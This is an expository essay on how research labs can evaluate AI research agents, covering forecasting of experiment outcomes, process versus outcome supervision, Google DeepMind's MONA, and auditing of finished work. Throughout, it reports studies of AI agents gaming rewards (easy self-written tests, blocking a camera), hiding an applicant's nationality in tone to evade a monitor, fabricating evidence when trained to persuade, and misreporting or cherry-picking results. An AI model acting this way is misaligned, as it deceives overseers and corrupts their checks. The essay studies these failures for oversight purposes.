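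The specialists' majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about as good as guessing. Counting only the most accurate specialist on each topic raises this to 60.0%, but nobody could have known in advance who that would be. The trained model, which could look up earlier papers, got 64.4% on the same pairs. It beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, and the researchers report no significance test. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, less than a careful reviewer might. Mathematical complexity often misled them into choosing the idea that did not work.

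The evidence for the model is firmer on the full test set, where it was right for 77% of 1,585 pairs. At least one idea in each pair appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model could not simply have remembered the result. It also stayed accurate on pairs where the older idea won, so it was not just choosing the newer one. It did less well on unpublished ideas from the collection that Si and colleagues used. When comparing each of these ideas with an existing method, it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), which could be due to luck.

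### Learning from outcomes and learning from reasons

The researchers trained this model in two ways, either showing it only which idea had won or teaching it to write out its reasoning before answering. No examples of good reasoning existed for this task, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write several explanations for each training pair, discarded those that reached the wrong answer, and trained the model on the rest.

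*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* repeats the comparison on Qwen3, a much smaller open model, with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Here the explanations came from published papers that discussed why one method beat another.

| Training | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) |
|--|--|--|
| None | 51.4% | 20–25% |
| Outcomes only | 77.0% | 77.1% |
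| Imitating written reasoning | 48.0% | 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | Not tried | About 71% |

The two columns come from different test sets. Both teams asked about every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%.

The 2025 team attributes the 48% to GPT-4.1 being close to chance before training, so that its explanations were often unsound even when the verdict happened to be right. Filtering out wrong verdicts still leaves bad arguments for right ones. The later results fit this only in part. Explanations from GPT-5, a stronger model, left Qwen3 at 25.5%, but explanations from papers also did poorly, and the researchers had only 170 training pairs with explanations of that kind.

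Reinforcement learning worked much better. It rewarded Qwen3 for correct verdicts and let the model work out its own reasoning. The model was about six points less accurate than the version trained on outcomes alone, but still well ahead of GPT-5, which scored 61.1% without special training.

The reasoning was less impressive. One version skipped the imitation stage and reached 72.7%, but partway through training it stopped writing any reasoning. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its verdict. Another version began to give superficial justifications, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither description had a date. A third wrote coherent explanations, but their coherence does not show that they produced its verdicts.

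Training with reasoning may still have helped the models cope with unfamiliar material. On the pairs from the 2025 study, the best reinforcement-trained version scored 67.5%, against 63.4% for the version trained only on outcomes. But that version gave the superficial justifications, so its stated reasons did not reflect what it had learned. On recent pairs from outside language processing, every version scored below 50%. The 77.1% from the main test is therefore a generous estimate of forecasting ability, because the ideas in that test came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas.

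The most accurate judge on each study's main test was the one that gave no reasons. A laboratory that accepted only well-explained judgements would have excluded that judge.

### Predicting the size of a gain

The agent that requested 500 GPU-hours predicted a gain of three points. Predicting the size of a gain is harder than predicting which idea will do better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five current models on this harder task. They collected 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning program, such as averaging its predictions with those of a second model. For each idea, the five models saw the program, its current score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score.

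Of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they shared about half their variation with the real outcomes. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 76% and 0.38. All five underestimated large changes. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

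Even an R² of 0.49 is useful for choosing among many ideas. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest has an expected gain over the average idea about 70% as large as the best idea's. But the test was probably somewhat easier than a laboratory's real choice. To get a spread of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, and telling those from improvements should be easier than ranking ideas that are all meant to help.

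Forecasts improve considerably when the forecaster can see the results of earlier experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 2,653 records of experiments on training and running AI models. Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of changes it had not seen, and its ranking was compared with the real one using a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average correlation was 0.51 without past records and 0.77 with records from the same research setting. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

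Records from other settings helped less, and using them crudely can produce badly wrong forecasts. A variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, had mostly improved results elsewhere. So a simple procedure that averages the results of similar past changes predicted that the variant would improve a small model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly how much worse without any records, because it could take the existing setup into account. An agent that justifies an experiment by citing similar runs may be making the same mistake as the averaging procedure, and a reviewer who knows the setup could catch it.

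Much of the value of a good forecast came from experiments that someone had already run and measured, so a laboratory that wants to judge research better in advance needs a reliable record of outcomes. This complicates the choice between judging research by its justification and judging it by its results.

### TasteVal

Research taste also includes deciding what to try next after a result comes in. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures whether a judge agrees with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) instead measure results, using eight machine-learning tasks that they wrote and kept private. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, which is the same in every run, writes the code. Each run has 40 hours on a single H100, a chip for training AI models.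 Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

Both figures are measured at the same score, which is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 70 after 40 hours and the model passes 70 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes with 50 after 40 hours and the expert reached 50 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

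Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental computing time as the best experts did. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-6 Astra had a multiplier of 1.60, but its interval runs from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may be no better than the experts.

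Recent models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but they don't go far beyond it. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores show no such acceleration. Those scores, measured relative to the experts, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the baseline.

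Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models could read the task, the description of the experiment and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the previous score gives an error of 0.61. No forecaster could get below about 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results each time. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and if the trend continues they will close 90% of it around October 2030.

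So the best model outperformed experts at running a series of experiments, even though models at the time were only moderately good at forecasting single results. A researcher who gets a score after every attempt can make many wrong guesses and still succeed. In a further test on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the result to be statistically significant, but a drop is what one would expect if much of the skill lies in responding to feedback.

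The experts were still better at judging whether a gain was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Another model classified 540 model submissions and found none that contained a component new to the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn, rather than the models, chose the problems.

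## What does demanding reasons in advance cost, and what does it buy?

A laboratory that insists on good arguments can exclude its most accurate forecasters, such as the version of GPT-4.1 that gave no reasons. Requiring arguments can also push funding towards safer projects and reward agents for sounding convincing. But it gives the laboratory a basis for decisions where it can't measure results, and some protection against agents that learn to game its measurements.

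### A penalty for risk

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) used NIH records to study what happens to risky work when a panel controls its funding. They examined 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015 under the R01, the NIH's standard grant for scientists who run their own laboratories. Scientists can apply to renew the grant when a cycle ends, and about 45% of cycles led to a renewal.

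Scientists don't agree on how to measure risk in research, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all calculated from the papers each grant produced. They then compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, controlling for factors including the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding.

| Measure of risk | What makes a grant score high | How much less often the riskiest tenth won renewal |
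|--|--|--|
| Extreme outcomes | Its most-cited and least-cited papers are far apart | 9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite its most disruptive paper but not the work that paper drew on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | It combines topics that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | It combines topics that nobody else funded through the same panel that year had proposed to combine | 4.0 points |

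Grants that used topic combinations only recently introduced to biomedicine won renewal more often, and their advantage was about as large as the risky grants' disadvantage. The panels instead marked down work that had erratic results or was unusual for the scientist or the field. This fits the common complaint that reviewers favour what they can already follow, although nobody measured how well the reviewers understood each proposal.

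These are correlations, and they come only from projects that had already won funding once. A renewal panel also sees what the last cycle produced, so part of the penalty may reflect disappointing results rather than a weak argument. Controlling for the number and quality of the papers shrank some of the gaps but did not remove them.

Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH's standard for risky projects is too high, though a funder might be right to hold them to a higher standard than safer ones. Their reason is that, on most measures, the penalty was heavier for new investigators, whose prospects a panel has the least basis for judging. A research agent with a short record is in much the same position. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also produced papers that patents cited more often, though for extreme outcomes this reversed after controlling for earlier productivity. One remedy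 they suggest is to fund proposals that a few reviewers strongly support, even if the average score is lower. This would keep merit review but make it less likely to reject unusual ideas.

### Arguments written to persuade

People who need approval adapt their work to the reviewers. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private funder, in which 78% said they would change their research substantially if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. An agent that has to defend every run could likewise drop promising experiments it can't justify, or make up a justification for them.

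Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured how training a language model to persuade affects how much evidence it invents. They used trial records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model played the prosecutor and another played a juror, who reported the probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to identify. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for how much it raised the juror's belief in guilt.

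After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were far more persuasive. The smaller of the two main models raised a stubborn juror's belief in guilt, which began at 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model used false information in nearly all trials if it had trained against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% if it had trained against a neutral one.

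The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, even when asked about them outside the trial, so a laboratory can't rely on asking such an agent whether its reasons are true. Making the models better at detecting fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. Combining guidance on acceptable persuasion with penalties for the unacceptable kind worked best.

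These were small models, and Wei and colleagues trained them directly on persuasion. A laboratory that only reads an agent's proposals puts no pressure on it to persuade. Using approvals as a training signal would create that pressure, and keeping whichever agents get the most proposals accepted may create a weaker form of it.

### The cost of checkable work

Requiring a model to explain its answers can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) starts from an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues on school mathematics. A model trained to give correct answers in a form that a weaker model could check got 60% right, while a model trained only to be correct got 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax.

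Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by using two models. The solver works out the answer, and the translator rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the solver with its translator got 56.9%. A single model trained to do both got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that this model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

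This favours asking for the explanation after the work, from a separate model if necessary. However, Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, even if the reasoning differs. Like Reichenbach's rational reconstruction, such a translation could help someone check the answer without revealing how the solver found it. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

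### The case for supervising process

The case for looking at reasons is strongest where nobody can see the outcome. Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit, made this case for machine learning in general in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together until the final result scores well. In a process-based system, by contrast, developers break the task into steps that people understand, and they supervise each one.

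One of Ought's examples is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. A careful reader defines the question, searches for studies, discards those with the wrong population or a weak design, and combines what is left. The reader trusts the conclusion because each step was sound, even with no correct answer to check it against. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they had built it from well-understood modules and deployed it by a well-understood plan.

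Ought claimed two advantages for process supervision. It can help with questions whose outcomes arrive too late or never, such as the long-term consequences of a policy. It also gives systems less incentive to game a measure of success. Any measure of a long-term goal is a proxy that can't fully separate what is good from what looks good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. If developers don't optimise the system against the measure, its training gives it no reason to corrupt it. Ought conceded that training the whole system for one metric will almost always produce a better score on that metric, and expected developers to face strong pressure to do it.

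In a comment on the essay, Ivan Vendrov objected that complicated processes may not be easier to understand. Vendrov would expect to predict a system's failures better by knowing what outcome it was optimised for, and in what environment, than by reading thousands of lines of human-written code that performed equally well. On this view, people might make better use of their limited supervision time by specifying the outcome.

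Anthropic's August study partly supports Vendrov. Adding one check for over-refusal kept an excessively cautious model from winning, and nobody had to assess the reasoning behind each method. But specifying the outcome better helps only if someone can eventually measure it, so Ought's first advantage still applies to research that has no usable measure.

### MONA

Ought described a way of building systems but left open how to train an agent that acts over many steps. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a specific training method with a similar aim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through a plan that needs at least two steps. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests might first write very easy tests and then poor code that passes them.

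Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does, normally encourages such plans. Counting the current step as step 1, ordinary training adjusts the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. Because the later reward for passing the tests counts towards the value of the earlier step, the agent learns to write easy tests.

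MONA replaces this sum with

*r*₁ + *A*₁

where *A* is the overseer's approval. After the agent proposes or takes a step, the overseer estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows. The agent receives this approval plus any immediate reward, and training uses only that total to adjust how the agent chooses the step. Rewards from later steps never flow back to it.

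The agent can still learn to act over long periods, because it learns to take steps that the overseer thinks will lead to good results. Training gives it no incentive to prepare a later trick that the overseer would not endorse, even one the overseer could never detect. But it still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on simulated loan applications, with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The agent first summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary, and this penalty stood in for the overseer's approval. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision in 70% of cases and nationality predicted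 it in every case.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made nearly perfect decisions, which it could do only by using nationality. It almost never triggered the monitor, but it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about 70%, the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

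Both agents received the same feedback on both steps and differed only in whether the reward for the final decision also shaped the summary. Rewarding good steps was therefore not enough by itself, because the ordinary agent learned to write summaries that satisfied the monitor and also carried the hidden signal. But the monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality, probably because the model was already reluctant to mention it before training.

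### What MONA gives up

The researchers did not want the 30 points that MONA lost on the loans. MONA's real disadvantage is that it can miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still mostly detect and fix reward hacking.

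The agent need not be limited to copying its overseer. If approval equals the true value of taking a step and then letting an expert finish the task, an agent that always picks the best step will do at least as well as the expert. An overseer may also recognise a good plan without being able to invent it.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), expects that demanding reasons in advance would severely handicap really capable systems. In his example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but an auditor who has not followed the project could not tell it from many similar questions that lead nowhere. Byrnes also expects an agent supervised this way to be poor at choosing actions for the information they will yield, which is the main reason to run an experiment. In Anthropic's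 April study, the agents worked better without a fixed workflow partly because they could run small trials to gain information.

Approval also has to be good enough for the agent to learn from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses another of the original test environments, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and score twice. In the data released with the original study, an agent trained in the ordinary way did this 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

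Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples what to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the agent may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

### Judging by outcomes and training on them

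Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking returned when outcomes influenced the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and they based approval on how well that decision scored. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer rather than on its real consequences.

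This restriction applies only to training, so people can still judge finished work by its outcomes. A laboratory could train its research agent on approvals, let it run the 500 GPU-hour experiment, and then use a held-out test to decide whether the three-point gain is real. If the laboratory never uses the test result as a reward, training gives the agent no incentive to corrupt the test.

Farquhar and colleagues used outcome checks to find out what training on outcomes had done. In their coding experiment, the agent trained in the ordinary way passed more of the tests it had written for itself, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had trained on. In a shorter account, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that a good held-out evaluation might reveal when MONA has produced the better agent despite its lower training score.

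The two uses of outcomes are easy to mix up. If a laboratory trains its next agent on records of the highest-scoring runs, it is training on outcomes, even if it collected the scores only to judge the work. An agent that sees scores while it works can also exploit them without further training, as Wen and colleagues' agents did when they extracted answers from the scoring service. MONA changes what an agent learns from its rewards, so it doesn't directly prevent this kind of exploitation. It also doesn't settle whether an agent should have to argue for an experiment. The overseer can ask for an explanation before approving a step, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may help the agent win approval for a bad one.

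### What reasons are for, apart from choosing

If the laboratory stops using arguments to choose experiments, it might still want them for other purposes, but a plain description of the work serves some of those purposes about as well.

An argument given in advance helps supervisors learn from a failed run. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that a risky project that failed and a poor idea can look identical afterwards, because neither produces a publication, patent or product. If the agent had said that the new order of training examples should help by preventing early instability, its supervisors could check whether the instability went away. They would then know whether the theory was wrong, or right but made no difference to the score. If the agent had only described the change, they would learn that this order did not help this model. They may be able to work out more from the training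 logs, but it is easier to fit an explanation to a result that is already known.

Reasons also help predict whether a result will carry over to a new setting. One of the April study's methods relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses, and someone who understood this could have predicted that it would fail on coding. A description of the method doesn't provide that understanding, but it lets other people test the method in the new setting. The laboratory may not need an explanation if that test is easy to run, but it has more reason to want one when the new setting is a production system or a patient.

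Catching errors early depends mostly on the description of the experiment. A reviewer with the code, the dataset and the planned comparison doesn't need a theory of why the idea should work to notice that test questions have leaked into the training data, or that the baseline had less computing time. An argument for the idea exposes a different kind of mistake, false assumptions behind the experiment, which a reviewer can't correct unless they are written down.

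Accountability needs a record of who proposed the work, who approved it, what the agent did and what it was allowed to access or change. A description and a set of logs provide this. But a public funder may also have to justify spending money on the work, and a person may need to be told why a decision went against them. Somebody has to give those reasons, and they have to be the ones that led to the decision. The loan agent's summaries discussed income, expenses and job stability, all proper grounds for a refusal, but the applicant's nationality determined the result. Farquhar and colleagues discovered this by changing the nationality and watching the decisions change.

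## What can be checked once the work is done?

Suppose the laboratory approves the 500 GPU-hours without asking for an argument, and the agent reports the gain it predicted. It trained ten small models for 50 GPU-hours each, five with the training examples in the new order and five with them in the usual order. The models trained on the new order scored an average of three points higher on the mathematics test. The agent hands over its code, data and logs, the ten models and a short paper.

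The laboratory can check this claim in four ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, and the strongest is not the most expensive.

| Check | What the checker takes from the agent | Rough cost for the three-point gain |
|--|--|--|
| Re-run the code | Code and data | A few GPU-hours to rescore the saved models, 500 to retrain them all |
| Rebuild the method | Written description and data | 500 GPU-hours, plus an agent's time to write new code |
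| Repeat the study on new data | Written description | 500 GPU-hours, plus new training examples and test questions |
| Test a consequence nobody optimised for | The trained models | A few GPU-hours, plus a suitable test |

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues use narrower terms for repeating a study. Reproduction means getting a result again from the original data, using either the original code or new code. Replication means testing the result on new data.

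### Running the code again

An auditor retrains one model in each order, using the agent's code and random seeds, and gets almost exactly the scores in the logs. This takes 100 GPU-hours and shows that the agent did not invent those scores or copy them wrongly.

Some agents misreport their results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers, starting from little more than a topic. The reported numbers did not match the saved outputs in 5% of papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% by Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% by Kimi Code (K2.5).

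These problems are hard to see in the finished paper. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference (5.42). Reviewing agents that could also open the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. The two kinds of reviewer also differed in other ways, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop.

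Re-running the code also repeats any mistake in it. If the agent's script let test questions into the reordered training data, every re-run will produce the same three points. Someone has to read the code to find that mistake.

### Four faults that a finished paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write them up. On a public benchmark, a system might do well because its language model had memorised the answers, or might choose a dataset because it was popular rather than because it was easy. The researchers therefore invented a task that neither system could have seen.

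Each example in this task is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each row. For example, the rule might accept only rows that have exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they controlled the difficulty and could design a separate test for each fault.

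| Fault | What goes wrong | The trap |
|--|--|--|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | The system picks datasets that flatter its method | Offer 20 datasets without revealing how hard each one is |
| Data leakage | Test data influence the training | Flip 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that honest accuracy cannot go much above 80% or 70% |
| Metric misuse | The system reports whichever measure looks best | Offer two equally valid measures and corrupt the data so that they disagree |
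| Post-hoc selection | The system tries many things and reports the one with the best test score | Reverse the test scores of five finished experiments and see whether its choice changes |

The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. When all the scores agreed, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores. When the researchers gave that experiment the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

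The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its benchmark datasets from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best known score on each dataset, and 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four datasets on the list. Neither system seemed to choose measures that made its results look better, though the order in which the measures were listed affected the choice.

Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs where the flipped labels should have made that impossible. It had sometimes used only part of the dataset or generated its own data, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

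Luo and colleagues then tested whether an automated auditor (Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025) could find the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Some faults had arisen naturally, and the researchers planted others by editing code and logs.

| What the auditor read | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|--|--|--|--|
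| The paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did about as well as guessing when given only the paper. Logs and code helped most with data leakage, raising correct verdicts from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows which data went into training.

The false alarms would still be a problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a given fault. At these rates, the auditor would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound projects, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

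### A newer auditor and its false alarms

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports three preregistered studies from November 2026, on scientific code, results and data. The main auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. In the code and results studies, it audited programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, because the system under test requires the auditor and the program's author to come from different companies. In the results and data studies, Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with fixed checks, ordinary programs that apply set rules.

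The auditor read each piece of code eight times and everything else four times. An item counted as flagged if any one reading found a serious problem.

| Material | Faulty items the model flagged | Sound items the model flagged | Faulty items the fixed checks flagged |
|--|--|--|--|
| Code, with the whole research problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% | Not tested |
| The same code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | Not tested |
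| Results fabricated consistently | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 | 0 of 25 |
| Data tables with an inserted fault | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 | 92 of 140 |

The fixed checks raised no false alarms in either study. In the results study, they traced each number in a report to its source and caught all 49 reports that didn't match their results files or logs. They missed all 25 fabrications, in which Dong wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the report. The model caught most of the fabrications by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the report gave 1,000 when the answer should have been 1.

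This worked because the programs were small. An auditor can't work out by hand what a language model will score after 50 GPU-hours of training, so checking the three-point gain requires re-running the training.

The model and the fixed checks tended to catch different faults in the data, and together they caught 112 of the 140. The model flagged a mean radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres, an impossible value that suggested someone had mixed up the units. It missed every table with duplicated rows or a shuffled outcome column, faults it could have found only by comparing many rows.

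The false-alarm rates are uncertain. Dong read all 12 flags on sound results and found that eight pointed to real defects in the test materials. In the code study, changing only the task description almost halved the false alarms, but the auditor also caught fewer faulty programs. Some of the remaining alarms counted as false may be correct, because the benchmark contains errors. The evidence comes from one code benchmark and four data tables, and models rather than people made all the ratings.

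A laboratory could use fixed checks to confirm that every figure in the agent's paper matches the logs, and use a model to look for leaks in the training script. A person would still need to decide which of the model's warnings were real.

### Rebuilding the method from its description

A second agent receives the data and the description of the experiment, but not the code. It writes its own training script and finds a gain of two points instead of three. Comparing the two scripts shows that the missing point came from the learning rate, which the original script also changed for the reordered models, though the paper did not mention it.

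A successful rebuild shows that the result does not depend on a hidden quirk of one program and that the description is complete enough to use. But both agents trained on the same examples and used the same test, so any flaw in the examples or the test affects both results.

Kohler and colleagues measured how well agents can reproduce the published results of 48 papers in economics and political science. One model extracted each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the methods, the blank tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the tables. The researchers compared its numbers with the published ones cell by cell.

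Most of the important numbers were regression coefficients, which express how strongly one variable is related to another. Depending on the agent, 78% to 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". For the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, more than 80% of the reproduced coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude the coefficients that an agent failed to produce, about a fifth of the total.

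The work took 8 to 35 minutes per paper on average and cost $0.93 to $7.54 for the agents whose costs were available. By comparison, recent human efforts have needed hundreds of trained researchers to cover a tiny share of the literature.

A failed rebuild is weak evidence against the original result. People had already confirmed that the code from all 48 papers produced the published numbers, so none of the mismatches meant that someone had invented a result. The most common cause of a mismatch was a vague or inaccurate description in the paper. One paper did not explain that its data recorded Democrats as party 200, and an agent assumed 100. Results also varied between runs by the same agent. When two of the agents repeated 20 papers, about half the coefficients differed significantly from one run to the next, although over 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade.

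Agents can also match a published figure without doing the experiment behind it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to rebuild figures from machine-learning papers. They call this replication, but in the narrower sense of the terms it is closer to reproduction. Faraday is a small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code. It is given the paper with one figure removed. It has only an hour on a seventh of a GPU, so it often has to run a smaller version of the experiment.

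One figure reported a test of whether skills an agent had learned in a game would help it with new tasks. Faraday ran the learning phase and then tested the skills. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the skills in by hand, including ones that solved the new tasks, so the attempt did not test the paper's claim.

Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of figures from machine-learning papers, the kind it had trained on. An AI judge gave the scores, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (a rank correlation of 0.19). The experts did not agree much with one another either (0.30).

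### Repeating the study on new data

The laboratory next trains models on a different collection of examples and tests them on newly written mathematics questions. The gain is 1.8 points, so the improvement did not depend on one dataset. If the gain had disappeared, the laboratory would not know whether the original result was a fluke or the new order helps only with certain data.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Human teams had already tried to replicate each claim on new data. Of the 39 claims, 20 had met the teams' criteria and 19 had not, so an agent couldn't do well just by confirming every claim.

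Finding new data was the hardest part. The best agents found everything they needed for only three of the 19 studies where suitable data existed online. About half of the 39 studies were experiments, which a replicator would normally have to run again to get new data.

The researchers then gave the agents the new data and the human teams' code, so that a failed search would not affect the later stages. The agent running on GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 76.9% of the claims, compared with 51% for always answering "it replicates". OpenAI's o3 ran the analyses just as successfully but got only 66.7% of the verdicts right, so running an analysis successfully did not guarantee a correct conclusion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

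A result can hold up on new data and still depend on one method of analysis. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) treats robustness to the choice of analysis as a separate question and describes a second benchmark for it. A robustness check on the reordered models might compare their median scores instead of their averages, or mark the answers by a different but equally reasonable rule.

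### Testing a consequence nobody optimised for

If the new order makes models better at mathematics, they should also do better on physics problems that need calculation. Neither the agent nor its supervisors used physics problems to develop the method, so they could not have tuned it to them. The laboratory gives all ten original models a physics test, which takes a few GPU-hours, and the models trained with the new order score about a point higher.

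This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than how to answer one set of questions. The earlier checks could all have succeeded without such learning, because a method that only teaches the style of a particular test will also work on new questions in that style. The agents that optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark in Anthropic's August study had this problem, and two other benchmarks revealed it.

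The flipped labels in Luo and colleagues' study worked on the same principle. They set a limit, hidden from the systems, on how high an honest result could score. Anyone who saw a score of 100% could therefore tell that something had gone wrong before reading the code.

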